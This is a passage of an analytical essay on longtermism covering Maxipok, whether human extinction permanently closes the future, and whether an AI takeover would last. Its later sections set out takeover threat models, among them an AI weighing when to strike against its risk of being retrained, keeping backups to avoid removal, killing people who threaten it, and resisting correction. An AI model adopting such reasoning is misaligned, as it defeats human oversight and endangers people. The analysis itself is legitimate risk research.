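Losing 1% of the resources forever would be a trajectory change, and losing nearly all of them would be an existential catastrophe. Losing half is harder to classify, because the definition of existential catastrophe refers to a "drastic" loss without saying how large it has to be. How good the outcome in the last row would be depends on one's ethics. Ten million billion star systems would have room for the common-sense utopia many times over, so someone who thinks the value of the future has a low ceiling could call that outcome close to perfect, as long as the AI systems created nothing terrible in their own territory.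 If they created suffering there, a large human share might not be enough to make the whole future good.

A settlement like this would need some way to last. AI-enforced treaties between countries would work only if each country could verify the other's AI systems. Humans who could inspect misaligned AI systems that well could probably have aligned them, so a partial settlement with AI would have to rely more on defence, at least at the start, than one between countries.

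### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

MacAskill and Assadi test Maxipok as a claim that could be true or false. In a comment on their post, collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objects that it is only a heuristic, and that Bostrom himself called it at best a rule of thumb. A rule of thumb can sometimes be wrong, as long as it gives better answers than the other rules people might plausibly follow. The world government example shows that Maxipok can fail, but to replace it, another rule would have to do better on average. Cotton-Barratt thinks the post argues too little for its own suggestions.

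The paper instead recommends that longtermists work on "grand challenges", meaning events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. These include the rights of digital beings and the ownership of space. The category is much broader than existential risk, which makes it harder to use. Another commenter points out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to destroy the world, but are far less likely to agree on which values to make permanent.

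Cotton-Barratt also proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that predictably move the future away from the best outcomes would make it less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. These lock-ins would then count as existential catastrophes, so people following Maxipok would already try to prevent them. He accepts exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that does not.

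Whether the weaker claim holds depends partly on what would have happened without the lock-in. If the future would otherwise have come close to the best, a lock-in that cut it to 5% of the maximum would be a catastrophe. But if MacAskill is right that a surviving civilisation should expect only about a tenth of the best feasible value, the same lock-in would halve the expected value. Harmful lock-ins would then have to leave less than 1% of the maximum to meet Cotton-Barratt's threshold. A dictatorship that wasted nearly everything might do that, but a flawed constitution or an unfair division of the stars probably would not.

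## Whether human extinction closes the long-run future

The calculations behind Maxipok give human extinction a value of zero. That is right only if nobody else ever does anything worthwhile in the part of the universe that humans might have settled, and whether anyone does depends on what outlives humanity.

### What outlives humanity

If AI systems kill everyone and go on building, they will still occupy the region. MacAskill thinks such a civilisation would plausibly stop aliens from settling here, and it could presumably also stop another species on Earth from developing technology. It would still be undecided what the AI systems do with the region and whether they keep it. Whether humans go extinct may matter little in this case. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a superintelligence that disempowers humanity, creates a future of almost no value and conserves *Homo sapiens*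 the way people conserve giant pandas. The long-run future in that scenario is about as bad as if humans had gone extinct.

If an engineered plague killed every human but spared other mammals, civilisation would end, but animals with large brains would survive. They would have hundreds of millions of years in which one lineage might develop technology. It would remain open whether one did, what it would value, and whether aliens would arrive first.

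A disaster that left little more than microbes would remove most of those possibilities. Evolution would have to repeat steps that took billions of years the first time, with perhaps one billion left. The region's future would then depend almost entirely on aliens.

### MacAskill's two estimates

If most other mammals survive, MacAskill puts the chance that another species would rebuild civilisation at more than 50%. If no species does, or if all life on Earth dies, he puts the chance that aliens eventually settle this part of the cosmos at around 50%. If both chances are exactly 50%, there is a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) that nobody takes humanity's place, and so a 75% chance of a replacement civilisation. This matches his illustrative figure that preventing extinction may be worth 75% less than if the region were sure to stay empty.

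The cut is that large only if a replacement would be as good, on average, as a human civilisation. Let q be the chance of a replacement and w its average value relative to ours. Preventing extinction is then worth 1 − q × w times what it would be worth if no replacement could arise. If q is 75%, a replacement half as good as us leaves 62.5% of the value, and one a third better leaves none. If the replacement would be better than that, human extinction improves the long-run future in expectation. The case for preventing extinction for the sake of the far future therefore depends partly on how good we think other civilisations would be, and we have never observed one.

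### Would intelligence evolve again?

Complex life on Earth has somewhere between 500 million and 1.1 billion years left. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, takes 500 million years as roughly the earliest that a brighter sun could make the planet uninhabitable. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, use 1.1 billion.

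Researchers usually judge how hard it was for life to get this far with a model that Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. In the model, life has to pass through a series of steps, including some "hard steps" that would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. On the rare planets where every step succeeds, each hard step takes T/(n + 1) on average, however difficult it was, and the time left over at the end has the same average.

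Hanson and colleagues use this to estimate n for the Earth, whose habitable period is about 5.4 billion years long. If the 1.1 billion years that remain are a typical share of that period, there have been about 3.9 hard steps (5.4/1.1 − 1). If the 0.4 billion years before life appeared are a typical share, there have been about 12.5. They take a middle estimate of at least six.

This method can't show how hard any one step was. A step that typically takes ten billion years and one that typically takes ten trillion would look the same in the history of a planet that got through both. The method also can't show whether the move from ordinary mammals to humans was a hard step. That matters most here, because surviving mammals would have to repeat only that step. If the move has a constant chance of happening each year, the chance of repeating it depends on the average wait as follows.

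| Average wait for another human-like intelligence | Chance within 500 million years | Chance within 1.1 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million years | 92% | 99.6% |
| 1.6 billion years | 27% | 50% |
| 50 billion years | 1% | 2% |

MacAskill's estimate implies that the average wait is below about 1.6 billion years, or lower still if the Earth has less time left. Mammals have existed for roughly 200 million years and one lineage has built a technological civilisation, which seems to favour the top row. But Tarsney points out that our existence may be misleading evidence. Only a species that has built such a civilisation can ask how likely that was, so we would find one success in our past even if it happened on only one planet in a trillion. He knows of no research that narrows the rate down much.

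If only microbes survived, intelligent life would be far less likely to evolve again. Life would have to repeat four hard steps, and its chance of doing so in 1.1 billion years would be less than 0.2% of the chance it had over 5.4 billion years, which was already tiny.

### Would aliens come?

Nobody has seen an alien civilisation, so the estimates rely on when humans appeared and on the fact that the sky looks empty.

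Hanson and colleagues argue that humans are surprisingly early if planets around longer-lived stars can host life. Most stars will outlive the sun, some by a factor of about two thousand. Under the Tⁿ rule with six hard steps, a planet that lasts ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing advanced life. On these assumptions, more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today. Their proposed explanation is that "loud" or "grabby" civilisations, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, will soon fill the universe. After that, no species can arise in empty space, so any species that finds itself in empty space must be early.

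We would see a slowly spreading civilisation long before it reached us, while one spreading at close to the speed of light would arrive soon after its light did. Since we see none, loud aliens must spread fast if they exist. Hanson and colleagues use this reasoning to estimate that loud civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and that we could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. If they are right, another civilisation will almost certainly settle this region after humans die out, possibly before any new species evolves here.

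The model assumes that loud aliens exist and that our date is typical of when they originate. The main support for these assumptions is that they would explain why we appeared so early, but our date needs no such explanation if there were fewer than three hard steps and planets stay habitable for less than about 50 billion years. Hanson and colleagues think that combination unlikely, because ruling out small, long-lived stars means assuming that advanced life can arise only in ways much like ours.

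Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, argues for aliens in a different way, using the self-indication assumption. This assumption gives more weight to theories on which observers in our situation are more likely to exist. It favours a universe where life is common, but not so common that another civilisation would already have overrun our galaxy. Together, these two considerations narrow the rate at which expanding civilisations appear to a range of about three orders of magnitude.

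The outcome then depends mainly on how fast civilisations can travel. Even if a survey of the whole sky found no expanding civilisation, Olson's formula implies that only about 5% of the universe would stay untouched for ever with civilisations spreading at half the speed of light. The untouched share is 43% at a fifth of light speed and 86% at a tenth. Our region would have a 50% chance of staying untouched at about 0.18 times light speed, close to the 0.2 that engineers are already aiming at for small interstellar probes.

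Olson calls the self-indication assumption the weakest link in his argument. It affects the result so strongly that almost nothing else in the calculation matters, which he treats as a possible reason for scepticism. MacAskill cites both papers in support of his 50%. Either paper would justify a higher figure unless expansion is slow, so his estimate seems to allow for a large chance that they are wrong.

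If some civilisations are hard to see, the empty sky is weaker evidence that civilisations are rare. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread through space without harvesting energy on the scale of whole galaxies. If so, the lack of a visible frontier is evidence against highly visible civilisations but not against quiet machine expansion. This makes it somewhat more likely that a region of space is already settled, but it also weakens the argument that aliens must expand quickly.

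### The case for much lower chances

MacAskill notes in a footnote that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also seriously threaten the planet's long-term habitability. His 50% estimate for a new species taking humanity's place assumes that most mammals survive, so it does not apply to disasters that wreck the biosphere. If AI systems cause the extinction, they may leave no opening for a new species.

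There could easily be no aliens close enough to reach us. Tarsney cites work by Anders Sandberg and colleagues, who found that plausible estimates of the rate at which intelligent civilisations arise span more than 200 orders of magnitude. Over much of that range, the accelerating expansion of the universe would keep even the nearest civilisation from ever reaching us. Without reasoning like Olson's or Hanson's, a chance near one half that such aliens exist is little more than a guess. Someone who distrusts conclusions about distant galaxies drawn from the date humanity appeared has little reason to accept that reasoning.

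The chance that a new intelligent species evolves on Earth and the chance that aliens arrive also aren't independent. MacAskill gives alien arrival the same 50% chance whether all life on Earth dies or intelligence merely fails to return. But if mammals lived on for half a billion years without producing another civilisation, that would be evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve anywhere. Suppose there is an even chance that intelligence is easy to evolve, so that a new species and an alien arrival each have a 90% chance, and an even chance that it is hard, so that each has a 10% chance. Each still has a 50% chance on average, but the chance that neither happens is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81, or 41%. The chance of a replacement is therefore 59%, rather than the 75% it would be if the two were independent. The real connection is probably looser, because alien intelligence also depends on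 the origin of life and other early steps, which have already happened for surviving mammals.

A replacement would also have to survive its own technology, and if humans die of theirs, other technological species may often do the same. Hanson and colleagues find that our galaxy is likely to have had even one other quiet civilisation only if fewer than about one in 10,000 ever becomes loud. Such low odds would also apply to humans if they survived, so they reduce the expected gain from saving humanity but don't show that humans are hard to replace.

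If the chance of a new species is 5% and the chance of aliens is 10%, the chance of a replacement is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 14.5%. Preventing extinction then loses about a seventh of its value rather than three-quarters. Current knowledge of evolution and astronomy doesn't rule out figures this low, or figures higher than MacAskill's. The direction of his point is more certain than its size, because any real chance of a replacement makes extinction less final than the zero in the Maxipok calculation implies.

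### How long the difference would last

Tarsney handles replacements and later catastrophes in one model. He considers an action that makes it more likely that an intelligent civilisation will exist a thousand years from now in the accessible universe, the part that anything leaving the Earth could reach. The difference this makes lasts until an event outside the agent's control, which he calls an exogenous nullifying event, leaves the world in the same state whether or not anybody acted. Negative events, such as a lethal pathogen or a self-destructive war, end the civilisation that the action saved. Positive events start a civilisation where there was none, because a new intelligent species evolves or aliens arrive.

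If such events happen at a constant rate r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). Adding up this chance over all future years gives

∫ e^(−rt) dt = 1/r,

which is the average number of years that the difference lasts.

Tarsney thinks it safe to assume that replacements come at most once every million years, so a difference made by preventing extinction would last at least a million years on average if nothing else intervened. MacAskill's 50%, spread over 500 million years, gives a much slower rate of about 1.4 replacements per billion years, and the difference would then last about 720 million years on average.

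But r also includes the catastrophes that may strike the survivors. A hazard of 0.1% per century already limits the future to about 100,000 years on average, and allowing for replacement civilisations at MacAskill's rate makes the difference last only 14 years less. If the hazard were one in ten billion per year, the difference would last ten billion years without replacements and about 670 million with them. Replacement civilisations therefore matter most to people who think a good outcome would be nearly permanent, and hardly at all to anyone who expects humanity to die out within a million years anyway.

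Tarsney's worked example shows how much depends on r. He compares spending a million dollars on reducing existential risk with spending it on public health in poor countries, which he expects to add 10,000 years of healthy life. He makes the very cautious assumption that the money spent on existential risk raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by two in a hundred trillion. If people settle the stars at a tenth of light speed, reducing existential risk does more good as long as r is below about 0.000135 per year, so that the difference lasts at least 7,400 years. If they never leave the solar system, r has to be below 0.000000012, and the difference must last about 83 million years. Tarsney thinks the annual chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth could alone exceed that limit. If so, such a species would be almost certain to appear within 500 million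 years, a more optimistic estimate than MacAskill's. Less cautious assumptions about the effect of the money and the value of life on Earth raise the limit to about 0.006 per year.

The model overstates how fully a new civilisation would replace humanity, because in it the difference between extinction and survival vanishes as soon as a new civilisation appears. A species that developed technology 500 million years from now would start with one planet. Human descendants spreading at a tenth of light speed would by then have travelled 50 million light years, nearly the radius of the Virgo Supercluster, which contains about 200 trillion stars. The new species might eventually catch up, since the last stars will burn for around 100 trillion years. But if aliens had taken the surrounding galaxies in the meantime, it would not, and human extinction would permanently shrink the territory of Earth's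 descendants.

### Permanent for humanity

Treating a new civilisation as equal to the lost one also assumes that both would do equally good things. In another of the *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider whether different kinds of beings would come to agree about what is good and act on it. If humans would agree with one another but not with aliens or AI systems, extinction would destroy nearly everything worth having by human standards. If careful thinkers of every kind would tend to reach the same correct view, a replacement might do about as well as we would. And if hardly any two beings would agree, most human futures are already close to worthless by any one person's standards, so less would be lost by replacing humans than it seems.

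MacAskill and Moorhouse find the common idea that only humans would agree less plausible than the alternatives. They assume that the best futures are a narrow target, and think that what humans happen to share is too loose to lead them all to it. That would take something stronger, such as arguments that persuade any careful mind, and it would probably work on aliens too. This argument is reasonable for the very best futures, but it has less force for someone satisfied with a common-sense utopia, which humans might reach without agreeing on much. A species descended from other mammals would at least inherit the capacity for pleasure and pain, but nobody can be sure that AI systems would have it.

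For anyone who values humanity for its own sake, extinction is a permanent loss, because *Homo sapiens* will not evolve again and nobody else will finish what people have started. But unless AI systems have already taken over the region, its long-run value may stay undetermined for hundreds of millions of years after the last human dies, and it could end up as anything from empty space to a civilisation better than ours. Extinction therefore removes less of the variance in long-run outcomes than its permanence suggests. If AI systems do control the region, its future is closed only for as long as they can keep control.

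## Whether an AI takeover would last

AI systems could seize control of the world and later lose it. For a takeover to be permanent, three conditions would have to hold:

1. The AI can run the economy it depends on without people.
2. No rival, human or artificial, can displace it.
3. Its aims stay the same as it improves itself or builds successors.

An AI that takes over but cannot run an economy may collapse and leave the world to whoever is still alive. An AI whose successors develop new aims might keep people out of power forever, but the long-run future under AI rule could still be almost anything.

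### Permanence as a premise

Joe Carlsmith, who worked on existential risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, distinguishes the damage AI systems might do while seeking power from a permanent loss of human control. His *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a probability for each of six premises about the period up to 2070, assuming each time that the earlier premises are true.

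| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, highly skilled AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power | 65% |
| People will have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power against human wishes will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
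| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

He gives disempowerment its own premise because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control. An AI that seeks power may fail to get it or keep it, since it may need to hide from people, obtain money, computing power and factories, and beat defenders who have their own AI systems.

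The 40% combines the chance that AI systems take control with the chance that they never lose it. Carlsmith gives no separate figures, so the other 60% includes both takeovers that fail and takeovers that people later reverse. If he thought that half of successful takeovers would end, he would have to put the chance of success at 80%. That seems too high for someone who says success is far from a foregone conclusion, so he probably expects most successful takeovers to last. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also treats disempowerment as a separate premise but leaves out the word "permanently", so anyone defending its final premise, that disempowerment is a catastrophe, also has to show that the disempowerment would last.

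In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner assume that an AI takeover would be irreversible because AI capabilities grow so much faster than human ones. They count as takeovers both cases where AI gains control against human wishes and cases where people willingly hand over decisions to cut costs or keep up with competitors. The growing gap between AI and human capabilities is a good reason to doubt that people could win a later contest with the AI, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI would keep working. One of the paper's scenarios ends with the AI shutting down.

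### Running the world without people

People can bring down an AI that depends on their work by refusing to do it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, therefore asks when AI systems could do without human workers. In a January 2026 post, Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself after every human suddenly died. Its robots would have to repair power stations and data centres to keep it running. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power sources. Eventually the AI would need new science, because it would use up the most accessible materials and might heat or pollute its surroundings.

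In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon AI could do without humans. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are a large part of the problem. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is of little use. He recalls that sidewalk delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago, but they still have not. He also points to unwritten knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

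Cotra thinks the main obstacle is robots' brains, which are improving quickly. Chip factories struggle to meet demand, so companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on what their workers know. A sufficiently capable AI could also read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and learn by trial and error. It might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny machines that copy themselves. Progress in software supports her forecast only to the extent that she is right that the brains are the main obstacle. Lee's examples are better evidence of how quickly companies build and repair machines than of how quickly an AI in charge of every factory would.

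An AI might also take control while it still needed people. Lee imagines one directing workers who wear cameras and earpieces, at least a decade before robots could replace them, though he doubts people would put up with it. He thinks the AI would need tens of millions of workers, because the jobs are scattered across the world and someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine there breaks. Cotra guesses keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people. But if the number fell to a few thousand, an AI could rely on volunteers or people it had coerced. She thinks AI systems might keep firm control of the world while still needing people for important physical tasks.

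An AI that took over would be vulnerable until it could survive without human workers. Suppose it had a 2% chance of losing power in each year before then. Its chance of reaching self-sufficiency would be 82% if that took ten years and 36% if it took fifty. An AI that seized control just before becoming self-sufficient would face hardly any of this danger, while one that seized control much earlier would face more of it and might also have to repair the damage from the fighting.

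AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* warns that an AI which kills everyone before it can run its whole supply chain puts itself at risk. If its power stations failed and it could not repair them, it would shut down for good, and the takeover would end with humans already extinct. The long-run future would then be about as open as after a plague that killed every human, with other animals and perhaps aliens as possible successors.

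### Rivals and successors

Growiec and Prettner expect a single AI to end up in charge. Software can be copied perfectly at almost no cost, so an AI could run copies of itself on all the hardware it controlled. If several AI systems emerged together, the slightly better one would improve itself faster and extend its lead until it dominated the rest. Their argument has the same weakness as Bostrom's argument for a decisive strategic advantage, since a small lead becomes overwhelming only if self-improvement keeps speeding up.

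Carlsmith thinks humans could lose power permanently even if no single AI ever took control. He compares their position to that of chimpanzees, which have no say in how humans run the world even though no person or government rules all of it. AI systems might likewise compete with one another indefinitely while people remained powerless. A war between them could still give people an opening, if one side wanted human allies or if both sides destroyed the machines that kept people under control. The war could also kill people, because systems fighting for survival would have little to spare for bystanders.

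A ruling AI could also lose control to its own successor. If it took over because people had not solved the alignment problem, it might not have solved that problem either. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that an AI that improves itself, like the people who built it, may create something more capable that has different goals. In a discussion of the paper, Salib adds that the danger is the same whether the AI builds a separate successor or rewrites its own code. If the new version had different goals, it would want to keep them and would refuse to change back.

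According to Salib, whether an AI would improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk from misaligned AI, and aligning its improved versions. An AI that could improve itself before it understood the risk might do so unaware of the danger. One that understood the risk but could not yet align its improved versions would hold back. One with all three abilities could improve itself safely. Salib thinks the safer orders are much more likely. An AI that held back would keep its aims, but its abilities would not grow, and they might not be enough to run a world economy or defeat its rivals.

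An AI that creates many new versions of itself could lose its original aims even if the risk at each step is small. If each version had a 99% chance of sharing its predecessor's aims, the original aims would have less than a 1% chance of lasting through five hundred versions. But an AI without rivals could avoid most of this risk. It could run faster or on more processors without changing its aims, spend centuries testing a new design before using it, and check its copies against one another using the methods in *AGI and Lock-in*.

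Competition would leave AI systems less time to test whether changes to themselves preserve their goals. An AI that spent a century on tests could lose to one that spent a week, and the system that cared least about preserving its goals might win. A single AI securely in power would therefore have a good chance of keeping its goals, whereas competing AI systems might keep humans out of power while the goals of those in charge kept changing. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI to lock in its values by default, but they accept that it might misinterpret its goals when it rewrites itself. An AI that tries to keep its values could still lose them this way, because it cannot resist a change it does not notice.

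### Survivors

People could regain control only if enough of them survived the takeover. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research expects about half of all living people to die in a takeover, and he puts the chance of complete extinction at about 25%. He defines a takeover as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all power by means other than honest deals with people. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

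Greenblatt thinks an AI with total power and no reason to spare people would probably kill them as a side effect of building its industry, for example by boiling the oceans or taking the Earth apart for materials. But keeping them alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, which would lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He sees about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to accept this loss, either because it cared a little about people or because others who did, such as aliens it met later, would reward it. He thinks a slight motive would not be enough in about a fifth of those cases, perhaps because the AI was impatient or because several AI systems were racing to expand.

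After adjusting for the chance of a stronger motive, he puts the chance that industrial expansion would kill everyone at 15%. He adds about 4% for an AI that wanted people dead and about 5% for deaths during the takeover, when killing people might help the AI win or secure its power. The total chance of extinction is roughly a quarter. If humanity survived, he would still expect about 35% of people to die on average, which brings the expected death toll to about half of all people.

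The figure for slight motives is easy to doubt. One commenter on the notes gives only a 10% or 15% chance that a misaligned AI would care about people at all, because training it to care in the right way would take the kind of success that prevents takeovers. The AI's sacrifice would also be small only as a fraction of its resources. A billionth of 10²² star systems is ten trillion, and an AI that valued each additional one equally might not give up that many for a species it barely cared about. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance of billions of deaths closer to 50% than to 99%, but that estimate also isn't based on data.

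*John Clark Levin's Shortform* gives an expected death toll of about 89% of people in an AI takeover. Levin thinks people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and would either defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage or force it to exterminate them. Defences also tend to hold until they collapse completely. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until there are too many patients, and an army can protect civilians from genocide until it loses the war. Levin therefore thinks an AI would rarely kill billions of people and leave the rest alive for long. His argument is strongest for a violent takeover. If AI systems already ran the armies and police, there might be no war, and people might live on without any power.

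Surviving an AI takeover would not be enough for people to regain control. The safest people for an AI to spare would be those who could not threaten it, and the survivors Greenblatt describes might live in a shelter on a ruined planet or as digital minds on computers the AI controlled. He also points out that an AI without complete dominance might kill most people because they could still threaten it. The AIs that people had the best chance of overthrowing would therefore have the strongest reason to kill them, unless those AIs needed human workers. Even if people regained control after one in five of the takeovers that humanity survived, Greenblatt's figures would imply that they reversed only 15% of all takeovers.

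People would also have to get rid of every copy of the AI. Carlsmith imagines an AI with so many backups that only an extreme measure, such as destroying all computers, could remove it. The AI could also use biological weapons without fear of infection. People would have one advantage, because the world's infrastructure was built for them, but that advantage would shrink as the AI rebuilt factories to suit itself. Any recovery would therefore have to come early, while the AI still needed people or had not yet defeated its rivals.

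### Would a capable AI wait?

A defender of permanence can reply that an AI able to take over the world could also foresee these problems, so it would behave well until it could hold on to power. Carlsmith accepts much of this. He thinks misaligned systems with long-term goals might cooperate for years after people start using them, and that more capable systems would be less likely to try to take power when they would probably fail. An AI might recognize the risk of getting caught almost as soon as it understood the benefits of power.

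An AI could also wait to take over until holding power was easy. Cotra describes a stage well beyond self-sufficiency, when people are worse than useless at any physical task with a measurable outcome and every country relies entirely on an automated military. She thinks taking over the world would then be trivial for AI systems. An AI that took over at that stage might still have to deal with other AI systems, but people would have almost no chance of removing it, because neither the economy nor the military would depend on them.

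Waiting also carries a risk, because the developers might retrain or replace the AI, or another AI might act first. Suppose an AI had a 30% chance of taking and keeping power if it struck today, and a 95% chance if it struck in five years. If it had a 25% chance of still being in place with the same aims by then, waiting would give it only a 24% chance of lasting power, so it would do better to strike now. If that 25% were 60%, waiting would give it a 57% chance, so it would do better to wait. Even an AI that calculated perfectly could therefore choose an early, fragile takeover, and whether it did would depend as much on how often people replace their AI systems as on how clever those systems are.

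An AI might also care little about the distant future. AI Impacts notes that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to protect its own survival, but also less reason to seize the world's resources. Greenblatt similarly says that impatient systems would gain less from taking over and would be readier to accept a deal. Levin doubts that AI systems will be so calculating. He says that when today's models defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or deliberately malicious persona. If more powerful systems behaved like this, some might act without any plan for keeping power.

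A fragile takeover could succeed at first only if an AI could defeat humanity but not run what it had captured. That combination is possible because the skills are so different. Carlsmith notes that an AI specialised in one field, such as hacking or designing viruses, can be very dangerous, and neither skill would help it maintain a chip factory. The combination would still be unusual, since most reckless systems would probably fail before they gained control. The reply therefore gives reason to think fragile takeovers are less likely, especially by AI systems that expect to stay in place, but does not rule them out.

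### Settled control and unsettled value

Even if AI systems kept control forever, what they did with it would still matter. Growiec and Prettner describe five ways an AI takeover could go wrong, each with a different effect on the people left under AI rule.

| What goes wrong | Example | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does not care about people | It uses all energy and materials to make paperclips | They die at once |
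| Its aims leave out something people need | It places no value on fresh water or oxygen | They die, perhaps only after a new technology lets the AI stop providing it |
| Its aims include something harmful | It produces a new and dangerously addictive drug | They die, at once or once the AI is rich enough to make it |
| Its growth has side effects that it ignores | Pollution builds up, or people lose their sense of purpose | The danger rises until they die out or can no longer direct their lives |
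| It stops working | It finds a way to reward itself without doing anything | They have to rebuild, perhaps from a primitive state |

The side effects could take a long time to become fatal. If the annual risk of human extinction started at zero and rose by a thousandth of a percentage point each year, people would have an even chance of surviving for about 370 years and less than a 1% chance of surviving for a thousand. The AI would stay in control throughout. People would get another chance only in the last scenario, and they might no longer know how to operate the machines they depended on.

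Growiec and Prettner also warn that an AI that starts with good aims could go wrong later. Given a takeover, let p₃ be the chance that the AI's aims are bad from the start, and p₄ the chance that good aims later go wrong and the AI resists correction. The chance of disaster is then p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄. If p₃ and p₄ are both 50%, the total is 75%, so a takeover that seemed to be going well might still end in disaster.

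Counting everything after human extinction as worth nothing makes sense if the aim is to measure human welfare, but longtermists also need to know whether an AI civilisation would do anything worthwhile. Carlsmith puts the chance that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe at 95%. He doubts that greater intelligence would lead AI systems to discover the right values, since becoming cleverer would not make an AI trained to lose at chess try to win, or to reduce poverty. But he accepts that AI rulers might be conscious, enjoy their lives or share some human values. Greenblatt mentions that training could leave an AI with a distorted interest in people, which might make the future somewhat worse than an empty universe.

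Suppose AI rulers had a 70% chance of creating a worthless future, a 20% chance of creating one 30% as good as the best possible, and a 10% chance of creating one half as bad as the best is good. The average would be about 1% of the best possible value, but 30% of lasting takeovers would lead to futures much better or much worse than that. Someone who learned only that an AI would rule for ever would know that people had lost control, but not which of these futures they would get.

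Some of the uncertainty about the long-run future would disappear once an AI was in power. If it had stable aims and no rivals, an observer who understood those aims could predict roughly what it would do with the universe. But if AI systems were still competing, or if each generation of AI wanted something different from the last, the outcome would remain uncertain even to an observer who knew everything about the world at the time. Human control would end permanently in both cases, but only a takeover by a stable ruler would settle the long-run value of the future.

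Whether a takeover would last also affects whether it counts as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith points out that an AI ruler could always create a splendid future in the sense that nothing would stop it, just as nothing stops a person from jumping out of a window. He therefore counts only futures that could realistically happen. No good future could realistically happen under a permanent ruler with fixed, worthless aims. One might still happen under competing AI systems whose aims change, though people would have no part in choosing it.

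## Failed takeovers and AI disasters that humanity survives

An AI that tries to take over the world may fail. People might shut it down within hours, or defeat it only after a war that killed millions. AI could also cause a disaster without seeking control, for example by helping a terrorist make a weapon or by badly misjudging an emergency. In all these cases humanity survives and stays in control. If a takeover succeeded and later collapsed, humanity would lose control for a time. The long-run future would still be open after a failed takeover or a disaster that humanity survived, but a terrible outcome might become either more likely or less likely.

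### Changing the course of history

In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead argues that what matters most about our actions is their expected effect on the general trajectory along which our descendants develop. He distinguishes three ways an action can do good. It can help people soon and predictably, as curing a child's blindness does. It can speed up development, as Thomas Edison's invention of a light bulb did, since someone else would otherwise have invented it a little later. Or it can change the trajectory itself, as writing the US Constitution did, because the framers could easily have written a different document and later generations have found theirs hard to amend.

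Beckstead counts preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme case of trajectory change. *Past and future trajectory changes* uses a narrower definition that excludes such cases. Under it, a trajectory change must be extremely long-lasting, morally significant, and something that would not have happened a little later anyway. An AI disaster that humanity survives might cause a trajectory change in this narrower sense by making laws or values permanently worse, and it might also make a later existential catastrophe more likely.

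*Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, by Toby Ord, provides a way to compare these effects. Ord draws a curve whose height v(t) is the value of everything happening to humanity at time t. If humanity's future ends at time τ, its total value is the area under the curve,

V = ∫ v(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = τ,

which equals the average height multiplied by the duration. The value of changing history is then the area between the old curve and the new one. This works only if value is something that we can add up and assign to particular times. It excludes, for instance, the view that each extra person matters less the more people have ever lived. Ord gives happiness in the far future the same weight as happiness now.

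He names four idealised ways to improve the curve, and a disaster could do the reverse of each:

- An *advancement* brings every later stage of history forward by a fixed time. A disaster could cause a delay instead.
- A *speed-up* makes progress permanently faster. A disaster could make it permanently slower.
- A *gain* raises the curve by the same amount at every later time. A disaster could destroy something that people would have valued for ever, such as a species.
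- An *enhancement* multiplies the height of the whole curve. A disaster could lead to oppressive laws that make every later century 5% worse.

The harm from losing a species grows with the length of the future. The harm from the oppressive laws grows with both the length of the future and how much value it holds at any given time, so it could be far larger if people settle other star systems.

### Fifty lost years against one percentage point

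Suppose humanity has a billion years ahead of it and every year is equally valuable. An AI disaster wrecks the economy, and for 50 years nothing worthwhile happens. Then history continues as it would have without the disaster, with the end date unchanged. The loss is 50 years out of a billion, or one 20-millionth of the future's value.

Suppose the same disaster also raises the chance of an existential catastrophe soon afterwards by one percentage point. The expected loss is 1% of the whole future, or ten million years, which is 200,000 times as bad as the 50 lost years (0.01 ÷ 0.00000005).

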